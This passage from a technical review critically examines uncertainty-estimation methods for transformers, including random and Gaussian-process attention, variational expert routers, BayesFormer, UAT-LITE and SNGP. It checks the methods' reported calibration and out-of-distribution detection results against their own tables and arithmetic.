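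The centroids add only a small matrix to the model, but measuring the spread still takes several runs (ten in Pei and colleagues' work), so the method saves no computation over MC dropout. For training, Pei and colleagues start from the ordinary classification loss and treat the random attention as a variational approximation to deterministic attention. Both parts of this objective concern the training text, and neither rewards the model for being less certain on other text.

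Their theoretical result doesn't fill this gap. It shows that if two keys are at most ε apart, their attention to the centroids differs by at most ε‖C‖/τ₁, where ‖C‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of centroids. SNGP's argument also needs a lower bound, which keeps dissimilar inputs apart. The centroids make this harder because every new key is an average of them, so a key from a strange sentence ends up among the centroids that the model learned from familiar ones. The noise can even have less effect on an unfamiliar key. If a key points in the same direction as a familiar one but is ten times as long, its scores are ten times as large while the noise g stays the same, so the choice of centroid becomes more predictable.

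### A spread in accuracy

Pei and colleagues trained small transformers, with a single layer, to judge whether film reviews are positive. They tested them on 25,000 more film reviews and on 500 customer reviews of products. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and its standard deviation over ten runs, or over ten separately trained networks for the ensemble:

| Method | Film reviews | Customer reviews |
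|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 87.00 | 65.00 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 87.01 ± 0.08 | 63.38 ± 0.76 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 86.06 ± 0.09 | 63.38 ± 1.74 |
| Ensemble | 86.89 ± 0.23 | 64.20 ± 1.59 |
| Random attention, τ = 1 | 82.62 ± 0.09 | 67.92 ± 0.63 |
| Random attention, τ = 40 | 87.42 ± 0.02 | 63.78 ± 0.29 |
| Hierarchical, τ₁ = 1, τ₂ = 20 | 87.63 ± 0.02 | 67.14 ± 0.40 |

The two rows for random attention show the trade-off. At τ = 1, the model does well on customer reviews but loses more than four points on film reviews. At τ = 40, the reverse happens. The hierarchical version does well on both, and its accuracy on customer reviews is almost four points above MC dropout's.

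That result concerns accuracy, but Pei and colleagues measure uncertainty by the ± figures. They interpret a larger figure on customer reviews as a sign that the model detects unfamiliar data. Much of the increase comes from the difference in test set size. If the same share of answers flips at random between runs, accuracy on 500 reviews will vary about seven times as much as accuracy on 25,000, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of reviews. The figures for the ensemble and for random attention at τ = 1 both rise by a factor of 6.9. The hierarchical version's figure rises by a factor of about 24, which chance doesn't explain, but the figure for MC dropout at a rate of 0.5 rises nearly as much, by a factor of 20.

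A second experiment used 8-layer models that judge whether sentences are grammatical. The score is a correlation between predicted and true labels, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. All of the classifiers were weak. The hierarchical version scored 20.5 on familiar sentences and 16.5 on sentences from other sources, and MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 scored 19.9 and 16.7. For both methods, the standard deviation was about 5.5 times as large on the sentences from other sources.

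Accuracy over a whole test set can't be used to identify which inputs the model is unsure about. If the model misclassifies a different ten reviews on each run, accuracy stays constant even though its answers to many reviews change. Pei and colleagues give variances for ten sentences, which range from 0 to about 0.010 for the five familiar ones and from about 0.003 to 0.013 for the five unfamiliar ones. The claim that the method matches MC dropout on OOD uncertainty is plausible, but the ranges overlap so much, and the examples are so few, that a claim that it detects OOD inputs would need an AUROC.

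### Attention as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process also predicts by adding up contributions from known points, with more weight on those similar to the new one. Sparse Gaussian process attention, a design from 2023, makes use of this resemblance. It replaces the softmax weight with a covariance function, so the output for a query q becomes

mean(q) = Σ_j cov(q, k_j) v_j

and the Gaussian process supplies a variance to go with it. The layer's output is now a distribution, and the next layer receives a sample from it.

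The variance depends on a set of reference points at which the process has learned what to output. With one reference point, a learned variance of s at that point, and the same covariance function as in SNGP, the variance at a distance d is

variance = 1 − (1 − s) exp(−d²)

The variance rises from s at the reference point towards 1 far away, so uncertainty tends to grow with distance from that point. Whether it also grows with distance from the training data depends on where the reference points are.

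In the direct version of the design, the reference points are the keys of the sentence the model is reading, so a line of football commentary supplies its own reference points. Covariance has to be symmetric, which ordinary attention is not, and the usual way to ensure this is to compute queries and keys with the same matrix. Each token's query is then identical to its own key, so the distance between them is zero and the variance is just s. The network has to learn s in some other way, and nothing in particular would make it raise s for football.

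A version that needs less computation measures the variance against a fixed set of learned reference points shared by all inputs. This comes much closer to distance awareness, since a query unlike any of the reference points gets a variance near 1. But training places the reference points where they reduce the loss, which may not be where the data are dense. The distances are also between vectors that earlier layers produce, so feature collapse can still make an unfamiliar input look familiar.

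The training objective is the variational one that Gal and Ghahramani used for dropout, with the original Gaussian process as the prior. The direct version has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every token, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the work of inversion by eight, compared with four for computing ordinary attention scores. Using a fixed set of reference points keeps the matrix small. In the paper's tests on text, images and graphs, the method had competitive accuracy, better calibration on familiar data and better OOD detection.

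Requiring symmetry limits what the model can express. In ordinary attention, "lost" can attend strongly to "card" while "card" attends only weakly to "lost". One remedy is to use two correlated Gaussian processes, which let the similarity between a query and a key differ by direction. In *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier designs for their symmetric covariance and heavy computation. They break the asymmetric attention matrix down into two sets of singular vectors, one for each direction, and keep only a small number of them. The matrix to invert is then diagonal, so inverting it takes only one division per diagonal entry. Chen and colleagues report excellent performance on familiar, shifted and OOD data. Their change makes the method faster and more flexible, but the method still depends on what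 earlier layers preserve.

### Choosing experts

Expert routing is another place where many of the largest language models could represent uncertainty. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and routes each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have a very large number of parameters without using them all on every token. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, found that all 18 openly released models in the top 50 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had this design.

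A router chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's vector u by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, applies the softmax to get probabilities p, and keeps the K experts with the highest probabilities. The output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

output = Σ over chosen experts of p_i × E_i(u)

Granite-MoE, a model from IBM with about 3 billion parameters, has 40 experts in each of its 32 layers and uses 8 per token. Each token's vector has 1,536 entries, so each router has only about 61,000 weights, and adding randomness there takes little compute.

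Li and Wicker also argue that routers need to represent uncertainty, because small disturbances change which experts they choose. They added noise to the token vectors and compared the experts chosen before and after, dividing the number of experts in both selections by the number in either. In Granite, this overlap fell to 0.42 at the highest noise level, meaning the router kept fewer than five of its eight experts. The overlap was 0.70 with one of their routers and 0.65 with a dropout router. But although the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of only 1% of the average vector length, it adds up to about 39% of that length over 1,536 entries. An ordinary router whose choices change under that much noise isn't necessarily brittle.

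### A learned covariance and a learned temperature

Li and Wicker propose two kinds of random router. The first treats the scores as a Gaussian distribution. A small network reads the token's vector and produces a correction Δμ to the ordinary scores and a triangular matrix L, from which the software draws

scores = ordinary scores + Δμ + Lε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The covariance of the scores is Σ = LLᵀ. A simpler variant gives every expert its own variance and no correlations. The full variant lets two experts with similar specialities rise and fall together.

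At test time, the router draws 35 sets of scores, averages their softmax probabilities, and then picks the top K experts once. Running a different set of experts for each draw would be closer to the Bayesian approach, but would lose the computational savings that make mixtures of experts attractive. The model therefore gives a single answer, and its uncertainty is estimated by summing the variances on the diagonal of the router's covariance matrix Σ.

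Training minimises the usual loss plus β times a KL term:

KL = ½ (‖Δμ‖² + sum of variances − number of experts − log det Σ)

This term is smallest when the correction is zero and every variance is 1. But larger variances tend to increase the loss, because the added noise in the scores can send tokens to worse experts. The network should therefore learn small variances for tokens for which the choice of expert matters, and variances closer to 1 for the rest.

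Training computes both terms on familiar tokens only, so the variance may not return to 1 on unfamiliar ones as it does in a Gaussian process. For those tokens, the variance is whatever the small network produces. In Li and Wicker's code, each diagonal entry of L is the exponential of a weighted sum of hidden units, with no constant added. If an unfamiliar token leaves those units near zero, the entry is close to 1, as desired. If the token activates the same units twice as strongly as a familiar one, an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the model looks more certain than it did on the familiar token.

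The second kind of router trains a small network to produce a temperature T for each token. It divides the scores by T before the softmax, then draws K experts at random from the resulting probabilities. The training loss includes the term −β log T, which favours a high temperature, and so a more even choice of experts, unless a sharper choice fits the data better. Because the choice is random, training again relies on the Gumbel-softmax trick. This router needs no repeated draws, but Li and Wicker warn that the temperature can collapse during training without careful initialisation.

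For both kinds, Li and Wicker first fine-tuned the whole model by training small added matrices. They then froze everything and trained only the new networks, in the ten layers where noise had disturbed the routing most. On Granite, the full-covariance router adds about 1.1% to the computation and the temperature router 0.7%. Running 35 dropout masks in parallel adds only 2.3%, because the masks apply only to the router.

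### Calibration of the routers

Li and Wicker tested three models on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday science. The ECE on 500 test questions, averaged over five runs for the random routers, was:

| Router | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.252 | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| Dropout | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| Full covariance | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
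| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The headline claim of a 94% reduction in calibration error refers to a drop from 0.252 to 0.015. On the same model, the dropout router removes 85% of the error. Its result varied by 0.028 between runs, which is more than the difference between the dropout and full-covariance routers. The full-covariance router's advantage over dropout is clearer on Qwen.

Li and Wicker's comparison lacks ordinary temperature scaling. It includes a baseline with a similar name, but that baseline changes the temperature inside the router, not that of the model's answers. Temperature scaling worked well for Guo and colleagues, so it could quite possibly work here too.

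Better calibration sometimes came with lower accuracy. On medical exam questions, Granite's accuracy fell from 0.550 with the ordinary router to 0.494 with either the full-covariance or the dropout router, and to 0.476 with the temperature router. On OBQA, it fell by about one percentage point or less.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

For the OOD test, Li and Wicker fine-tuned the models on OBQA and asked whether signals from the router could separate its questions from others. Two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, are near OOD. Medical questions (MedMCQA) and questions on professional law (MMLU-Law) are far OOD. In the table of AUROCs for Granite, "entropy" means the entropy of the router's probabilities over experts:

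| Router | Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | Entropy | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.655 |
| Dropout | Variance of scores | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Separate variances | Entropy | 0.622 | 0.642 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| Separate variances | Learned variance | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.737 |
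| Full covariance | Entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Full covariance | Learned variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Temperature | Entropy | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| Temperature | Learned temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |

The learned variance tended to be larger on medicine and law, although nothing in the objective encouraged this. On ARC-Easy, none of the signals performed noticeably better than the ordinary router.

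Dropout accounts for much of the gain. Measuring the variance of the scores under dropout masks raised the average from 0.652 to 0.717, and learning a full covariance raised it by a further 0.032. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek follow the same pattern, with further gains of 0.031 and 0.033. Li and Wicker don't report how much these figures vary between runs, so the consistency across models is reassuring.

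The paper credits the full-covariance router's advantage to the correlations between experts. But its uncertainty signal adds up the variances in the covariance matrix Σ and ignores the other entries, so it can't measure correlations directly. Modelling the correlations may still have helped the network learn better variances, but the gain over a router that models each variance separately is only 0.012.

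Oddly, the temperature router's learned temperature is no better than chance at spotting unfamiliar questions, yet the entropy of the probabilities it produces does almost as well as the best signal in the table. Li and Wicker suggest that the temperature and the scores are informative in combination. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary router's probabilities are too sharp or too flat for their entropy to be useful, and that a different temperature, even the same one for every token, would make entropy rank the inputs better. Adding a router with one fixed temperature to the OOD test would show whether this is the case.

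The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of method. With dropout in the last ten layers of Granite, the AUROC on law questions was 0.703. Moving the dropout to the ten layers most sensitive to noise raised it by 0.090, to 0.793. Switching from dropout to a full covariance in those layers added another 0.041.

Li and Wicker conclude that the router's variance is a better OOD signal than standard predictive entropy, but the entropy in their table measures uncertainty about which experts to use rather than which answer to give. They don't compare the variance with the model's probabilities for answers A, B, C and D, which are available without a new router, or with MC dropout through the whole network. Their test therefore shows that the learned variance is the best of the router's signals, but not whether it is better than signals from elsewhere in the model.

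## Can dropout itself be built into the architecture?

In Li and Wicker's tests, dropout masks in the router accounted for much of the improvement over an ordinary router. Two designs make dropout a larger part of the transformer. BayesFormer trains a transformer with dropout masks placed according to variational theory. UAT-LITE, from February 2026, keeps a pretrained transformer's weights but uses the spread that dropout causes to change attention during inference.

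### Where the theory puts the masks

Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument about dropout covered plain networks in which one layer feeds the next. Cinquin, Immer and colleagues wrote in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers* (2021) that nobody had yet improved a transformer's uncertainty estimates with Bayesian inference. Sankararaman, Wang and Fang extended Gal and Ghahramani's argument to transformers in *BayesFormer* (2022).

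As in the original argument, each sample from the variational distribution sets random rows of every weight matrix to zero (columns, in Gal and Ghahramani's notation), so the theory puts a mask on the input to every learned matrix. Ordinary transformers have their masks elsewhere:

| Place | Usual dropout | BayesFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | One mask on the finished embedding | Separate masks on words and positions, before the lookup |
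| Input to attention | None | Independent masks for queries, keys and values |
| Attention weights | Mask after the softmax | None |
| Input to the feed-forward network | None | Mask on the whole input |

The dropout mask on the attention weights is removed because the model computes those weights for each sentence. They aren't learned parameters, so the posterior doesn't cover them.

BayesFormer draws a separate dropout mask for each of the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values, in every layer and attention head. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the query for "lost" uses 90% of the numbers in its token's vector, and the key for "card" uses a different 90%. On average, 81% of the positions are kept by both masks.

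Masking before the lookup removes whole words. For example, zeroing the lookup table's row for "card" removes that word's entire vector. Positions have their own mask, so the model may also receive "card" without its position in the sentence.

Strictly, the derivation also requires dropout to remove the same entries from every token's vector in a sentence, because zeroing a row of a weight matrix has that effect. Ordinary dropout removes different entries from different tokens. Sankararaman and colleagues don't mention this requirement.

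The derivation also has the weaknesses of the original argument, so it determines where the dropout masks go but doesn't show that the resulting spread is the right size.

### BayesFormer's results

Sankararaman and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base and a BayesFormer version of it on the same 16 gigabytes of text, then fine-tuned both on eight language tasks. They repeated this with a smaller collection, English Wikipedia alone, and also trained models for long sequences and for translation. Higher scores are better throughout:

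| Test | Usual dropout | BayesFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language tasks, average | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| Grammar | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Grammar, Wikipedia only | 21.3 | 32.1 |
| Sentence inference | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| Sentence inference, Wikipedia only | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Five long-sequence tasks, average | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| German–English translation | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The gains are small with the full pretraining data and larger with less data, which fits dropout's usual role of preventing overfitting. When the researchers fine-tuned both models to recognise paraphrases, RoBERTa started to overfit in the third of ten rounds, while BayesFormer's held-out loss kept falling.

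It is less clear that the theory explains the improvement. For translation, Sankararaman and colleagues kept the existing dropout rates and gave the new masks a rate of 0.05, so BayesFormer had more noise as well as noise in different places. A fairer test would give the ordinary model the same total amount of dropout. They also didn't include a model pretrained without dropout, which did better than one pretrained with dropout in Liu, Bauer and Manning's experiments.

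None of these scores measures uncertainty. The only test that does, indirectly, had the model choose its own training data. Sankararaman and colleagues fine-tuned on a random 10% of the grammar sentences, ran 11 dropout passes on each of the rest, and labelled those with the highest mutual information. With few labels, BayesFormer scored more than four points above both RoBERTa and random choice. The advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew.

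Foong and colleagues' ship-propulsion test compared chosen records with random ones using the same kind of model. That matters here because BayesFormer is better at the grammar task to begin with, especially when data are scarce. Some of the four points could therefore come from BayesFormer being a better classifier rather than from its choosing more useful sentences. Sankararaman and colleagues don't say which model they trained on the random sentences. They also don't report calibration or OOD detection, so BayesFormer did not close the gap that Cinquin and colleagues described.

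### How UAT-LITE changes attention

UAT-LITE needs no new training. It takes a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT-base and makes M passes, usually five or ten. In each pass the software does the following:

1. Draw dropout masks and compute each token's embedding.
2. Run the transformer, giving less attention to tokens whose embeddings varied more in the earlier passes.
3. Record the logits and update the estimate of how much each token's embedding varies.

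It then averages the logits of all the passes. The uncertainty score for token j is the standard deviation of each of the d numbers in its embedding, averaged over those numbers:

U_j = (1/d) Σ_i sd(z_ji)

where z_ji is number i in the embedding of token j. If a_ij is the ordinary attention weight from token i to token j, the new weight is

a′_ij = a_ij exp(−λU_j) / Σ_k a_ik exp(−λU_k)

with λ set to 0.5. The first pass has no earlier passes to draw on, so every U_j starts at zero. After one pass there is still no spread to measure, which means that the penalty first has an effect in the third pass. All the layers use the same scores.

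Suppose "lost" gives a weight of 0.6 to "card" and weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to two other tokens. If U is 0.4 for "card" and 0.2 for the other two, the weights become 0.58, 0.32 and 0.11. Only differences in U between tokens affect the weights, so if U were 0.4 for every token, the penalties would cancel and attention would not change.

### What the token score measures

In BERT, dropout is the last operation on the embedding. As in the single-weight example, the mask entry that multiplies each number e has a variance of p/(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the product is

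|e| × √(p / (1 − p))

At UAT-LITE's dropout rate of 0.1 for embeddings, the square root is exactly one third, so U_j is one third of the mean absolute value of the embedding's numbers. For example, a token with the embedding (3, −6) has spreads of 1 and 2 and a score of 1.5, and one with the embedding (6, −12) has a score of 3.

On this derivation, the score measures the size of the embedding. The embedding comes before any attention step, so "lost" gets the same score in "I lost my card last night" as in "City lost last night", apart from a small effect of its position. An unfamiliar word gets a high score only if its vector is large. Size might still be informative, since training can leave rare and common words with vectors of different sizes, but it can be computed directly from the embedding without several dropout passes.

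BERT also normalises each embedding just before dropout, which removes most of the differences in size. The scores should then be similar for all tokens, and similar scores barely change the attention weights. With ten passes and BERT-base's 768 numbers per embedding, random variation in the masks moves each score by about 3%, which could be as large as the real differences between tokens.

### The developers' own checks

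UAT-LITE's developers considered the possibility that their score reflects embedding size, and in appendix D.8 of the paper they report three checks.

They first multiplied all the embeddings by 0.5, 2 or 4. If U measured size, every score would change by the same factor and the ranking of tokens would stay the same, giving a rank correlation of 1. The actual correlations were between 0.10 and 0.23. They then compared the scores with the lengths of the embedding vectors and found correlations close to zero (−0.01 on one dataset and −0.03 on another). They conclude that size doesn't explain the score.

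These results appear to contradict the derivation, but the developers may have run the rescaling check on a different score. The check's reference results differ from those of the standard score but match those of an alternative, the coefficient of variation, to the last decimal on all four performance measures and both datasets. The coefficient of variation divides each number's spread by the number's size. By the derivation, this ratio is √(p/(1 − p)) for every number in every token, so the score varies only because the masks are random. A ranking based on such variation would hardly carry over from one run to the next, and it would be unrelated to the length of the vectors. Normalisation could also explain the second result, because the score has little to correlate with when the vectors are nearly equal in length.

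Random variation can't explain all the results in the appendix. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the token score had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the mutual information of the model's predictions, though the ordinary correlation was only 0.08. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model judges whether a passage answers a question, the rank correlation was 0.17. But the SQuAD model in these checks was right only 50% of the time, so its results are weak evidence.

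The last check compared four definitions of the score. Three of them gave identical results to four decimal places for calibration, log-loss, accuracy and selective prediction, which the developers interpret as robustness. One of the three sums the variances of all the numbers in an embedding, while the standard score averages their standard deviations, so the two penalties should be very different in size. Identical results would also be expected if the penalty had almost no effect on the answers.

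The label "Q-only default" in one of the tables suggests how that could happen. If it means that the penalty depends only on the token doing the attending, the penalty lowers every score in the softmax by the same amount and leaves the weights unchanged. The published algorithm, however, applies the penalty to the token receiving attention.

### Calibration

The abstract claims that UAT-LITE lowers ECE by about 20% on average compared with fine-tuned BERT-base, across SQuAD 2.0, MNLI and film reviews. The averages in the main table of the latest version support a smaller figure:

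| Method | Average ECE | Reduction from BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.107 | |
| UAT-LITE | 0.096 | 10% |
| MC dropout, one variant | 0.089 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 | 65% |
| SNGP | 0.010 | 91% |

Averaging the tasks' individual percentage reductions could give a different result from the 10% here. But an earlier version of the paper gave averages of 0.117 and 0.094, a 20% reduction, so the abstract may be out of date.

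UAT-LITE's developers warn that SNGP's figure is sensitive to implementation, so its lead deserves some caution. Even without SNGP, the case for UAT-LITE is difficult to make, because one form of MC dropout did better without any change to attention, and temperature scaling did far better by fitting a single number. The developers present UAT-LITE as a complement to temperature scaling, and one can apply both.

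The developers report that the attention change alone reduced ECE by 21% on SQuAD 2.0, while masks on the embeddings alone made calibration slightly worse. The benefit also varies with the model. In single runs, ECE fell by 58% in a BERT model with 11 million parameters and by 53% in BERT-base, but rose by 13% in BERT-large.

UAT-LITE also doesn't help much with typing errors. After the developers swapped 5% of the characters in film reviews, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.133 for the ordinary model and from 0.055 to 0.132 for UAT-LITE.

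On medical exam questions (MedQA), UAT-LITE combined with temperature scaling answered only 25.0% of the 1,273 questions correctly, which is what guessing would give in the usual version with four options per question. Its ECE was still almost perfect, at 0.0006, because its confidence closely matched that low accuracy, as with the useless classifier that always answers "lost card" with a confidence of 0.4. Its confidence was also nearly useless for deciding which answers to trust. The average error rate along the risk–coverage curve was 0.749, compared with 0.750 on all the questions.

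### The test under distribution shift

MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has a "matched" test set, from the same kinds of writing as the training data, and a "mismatched" set from other kinds. An earlier version of the UAT-LITE paper reported these ECEs, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.289 | 0.302 |
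| UAT-LITE | 0.022 | 0.015 |

The reduction is much larger than the 10% in the main table. However, the model was more accurate on the mismatched set than on the matched one, so the "shifted" text was, if anything, easier for it. UAT-LITE's lower ECE on the mismatched set is therefore weak evidence that it handles unfamiliar text well.

The baseline also looks too weak. An ECE of 0.289 on MNLI is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.107, or even 0.117, over several tasks for the same model. Its accuracy is low too. In the latest appendix, BERT-base had a confidence of at least 0.7 on 70% of the MNLI items and got 80% of those right, so its accuracy on all the items is presumably lower. Sankararaman and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa-base, a model of similar size, scored 84.9% on all of MNLI, and 82.1% when they pretrained it on Wikipedia alone. A poorly fine-tuned baseline is easier to improve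 on than a good one.

The latest version adds harder tests on four other datasets. HANS contains sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer, ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool models, SNLI pairs come from image captions, and IMDb contains film reviews. The ECEs were:

| Test set | BERT-base | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.309 | 0.228 | 0.251 | 0.240 |
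| ANLI | 0.421 | 0.341 | 0.392 | 0.404 |
| SNLI | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| IMDb | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.096 | 0.105 |

Temperature scaling was better calibrated than UAT-LITE on all four datasets, and MC dropout was better calibrated than UAT-LITE on three. Temperature scaling did better here than in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted photographs. But every method's accuracy was below chance on HANS and ANLI, so lowering confidence would have improved any method's ECE on those two.

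UAT-LITE's most interesting gain was also on HANS, where accuracy rose from 34% to 56% on one type of pair in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The developers take this as a sign that the method suppresses misleading evidence. But HANS has equal numbers of pairs in which the second sentence does follow, and accuracy on both kinds together rose only from 47.5% to 48.1%. Accuracy on pairs where it does follow must therefore have fallen by about 20 points. The model seems to have become more likely to answer "doesn't follow", whether or not that was correct.

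### Selective prediction and running time

A method with mediocre calibration could still be useful for selective prediction if it ranked cases well. The earlier version reported large gains in ranking. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.164 to 0.053 on MNLI and from 0.447 to 0.289 on SQuAD 2.0.

The latest appendix does not show these gains. On MNLI, the area was 0.145 for BERT-base and 0.148 for UAT-LITE, and on SQuAD 2.0 it was 0.319 and 0.318. On the four harder datasets, UAT-LITE was worse than the ordinary model on three and equal on ANLI. These results give little reason to use UAT-LITE's confidence instead of BERT's softmax probability to choose which cases to answer.

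UAT-LITE is also slow. The developers timed batches of 32 sentences on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. BERT-base took 63 milliseconds per batch, and temperature scaling added 0.2 milliseconds. UAT-LITE with ten passes took 1,427 milliseconds, 22.7 times as long as BERT-base. Ten passes alone would account for a factor of ten, so the rest presumably comes from the modified attention step and from tracking the embeddings. Using five passes would roughly halve the time, and calibration was only slightly worse with five in the developers' tests on SQuAD 2.0.

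With ten passes, UAT-LITE is also more than four times slower than a deep ensemble of five networks. But it requires less training and storage, since it uses only BERT-base's 109 million parameters, while the ensemble uses 547 million and requires five rounds of fine-tuning.

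## Which approach recognises out-of-distribution inputs better?

In theory, SNGP should recognise unfamiliar inputs better than MC dropout, because its output layer responds to distance from the training data and dropout masks do not. In most direct comparisons it does, but its advantage varies widely, and one independent team couldn't get SNGP to train properly.

### Requests that fit no label

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on a transformer in their 2020 paper. They fine-tuned BERT-base on CLINC, a set of digital-assistant requests covering 150 intents. CLINC also contains 1,500 out-of-scope requests, which match none of the intents and were left out of training. These are short requests like the rest, so they are closer to near OOD than to far OOD, as is a request to the bank's classifier to add a sister to an account. MC dropout used ten passes, the ensemble had ten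 separately trained networks, and each result is an average over ten random seeds.

Besides AUROC, the paper reports AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, one gradually lowers the score threshold for flagging an input as OOD. At each threshold, recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall.

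Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how many familiar inputs the test contains. In the earlier example with three bank messages and two foreign texts, both measures are 0.83. With ten times as many bank messages and the same scores, AUROC stays at 0.83 but AUPR falls to 0.58, because ten bank messages now score between the two foreign texts instead of one. A random score gets an AUPR about equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test.

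| Method | AUPR (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.757 | 0.024 | 10 ms |
| MC dropout | 0.799 | 0.021 | 86 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.862 | 0.013 | 84 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.733 | 0.037 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.831 | 0.075 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 0.880 | 0.014 | 17 ms |

SNGP detected out-of-scope requests best, slightly ahead of the ensemble and well ahead of MC dropout. Its AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for ordinary BERT. Given one in-scope and one out-of-scope request, ordinary BERT therefore ranks them in the wrong order about one time in ten, and SNGP about one time in 32.

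Adding only SNGP's Gaussian process layer to BERT raised AUROC to 0.941, more than half of the gain from full SNGP. Adding only spectral normalization raised AUROC to 0.922 but lowered AUPR, so it isn't clear that it helps by itself. SNGP combines the two and scored higher on both measures than either did alone.

Calibration depended even more on the combination. Each change alone made ECE worse, and the Gaussian process layer tripled it, yet the full method had a lower ECE than ordinary BERT. This is surprising because the normalization in BERT affects only one small layer after the transformer. The ECE figures also need some caution. Liu and colleagues say they measured calibration on normal and out-of-scope requests together, but an out-of-scope request has no correct label among the 150 intents, so the result depends on how they counted such requests.

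Adding dropout passes to a Gaussian process layer didn't help. The combined baseline had an AUPR of 0.803, lower than the Gaussian process layer alone and about the same as ordinary MC dropout, and took 88 milliseconds. DUQ, which measures distance to one centroid per label, reached an AUPR of 0.806 in 16 milliseconds, but its ECE of 0.059 was more than twice that of ordinary BERT.

SNGP took 17 milliseconds, about a fifth as long as MC dropout or the ensemble and 7 milliseconds longer than ordinary BERT. Spectral normalization changes the weights only during training, so it should not slow the model at test time, but the version with spectral normalization alone also took 17 milliseconds. Some of the extra time therefore seems to come from the software or the timing method, and may be avoidable.

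### The same methods on photographs

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a convolutional network, so these results are only indirect evidence about transformers. They trained it on either CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animal and vehicle, or CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The OOD images were photographs of house numbers, which are far OOD, or the other CIFAR set, which is near OOD. MC dropout again used ten passes and the ensemble ten networks. The AUPRs were:

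| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| MC dropout | 0.971 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |

(Each column names the training set, then the OOD set.)

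SNGP led in all four tests, but the results for MC dropout were inconsistent. With house numbers as the OOD images, MC dropout raised AUPR by 0.19 when the network had trained on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.05 when the network had trained on CIFAR-100. It made almost no difference on the two near-OOD tests.

That test doesn't separate the methods well, since every method except the ordinary network scored at least 0.96, including spectral normalization alone. The ordinary network's 0.781 is also weaker than it looks, because random guessing would score 0.72 if Liu and colleagues used the full test sets and counted the house numbers as the class to detect. The house-number test set has about 26,000 images and each CIFAR test set has 10,000.

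The choice of uncertainty score may also have helped SNGP. For photographs, Liu and colleagues used u, the score based on the size of the logits, which they say works better for distance-aware models. In an ordinary classifier, the overall level of the logits means much less, because little in training besides weight decay determines it. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but if the logits are 4, 1 and 0, it lowers u from 0.05 to about two millionths. In SNGP, the Gaussian process makes the logits return to zero away from the training data, so their level is more informative. A fairer comparison would let each method use a score that suits it, such as mutual information for MC dropout and the ensemble.

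SNGP and the ensemble were about equally good on distorted photographs. The ECEs on distorted CIFAR-10 images were 0.153 for the ordinary network, 0.116 for MC dropout, 0.090 for SNGP and 0.087 for the ensemble. The ensemble was also the most accurate, at 77.9%, compared with 74.6% for SNGP and 72.9% for the ordinary network. MC dropout improved calibration but lowered accuracy to 70.0%. On distorted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP had the lowest ECE, at 0.117, compared with 0.138 for the ensemble and 0.202 for MC dropout.

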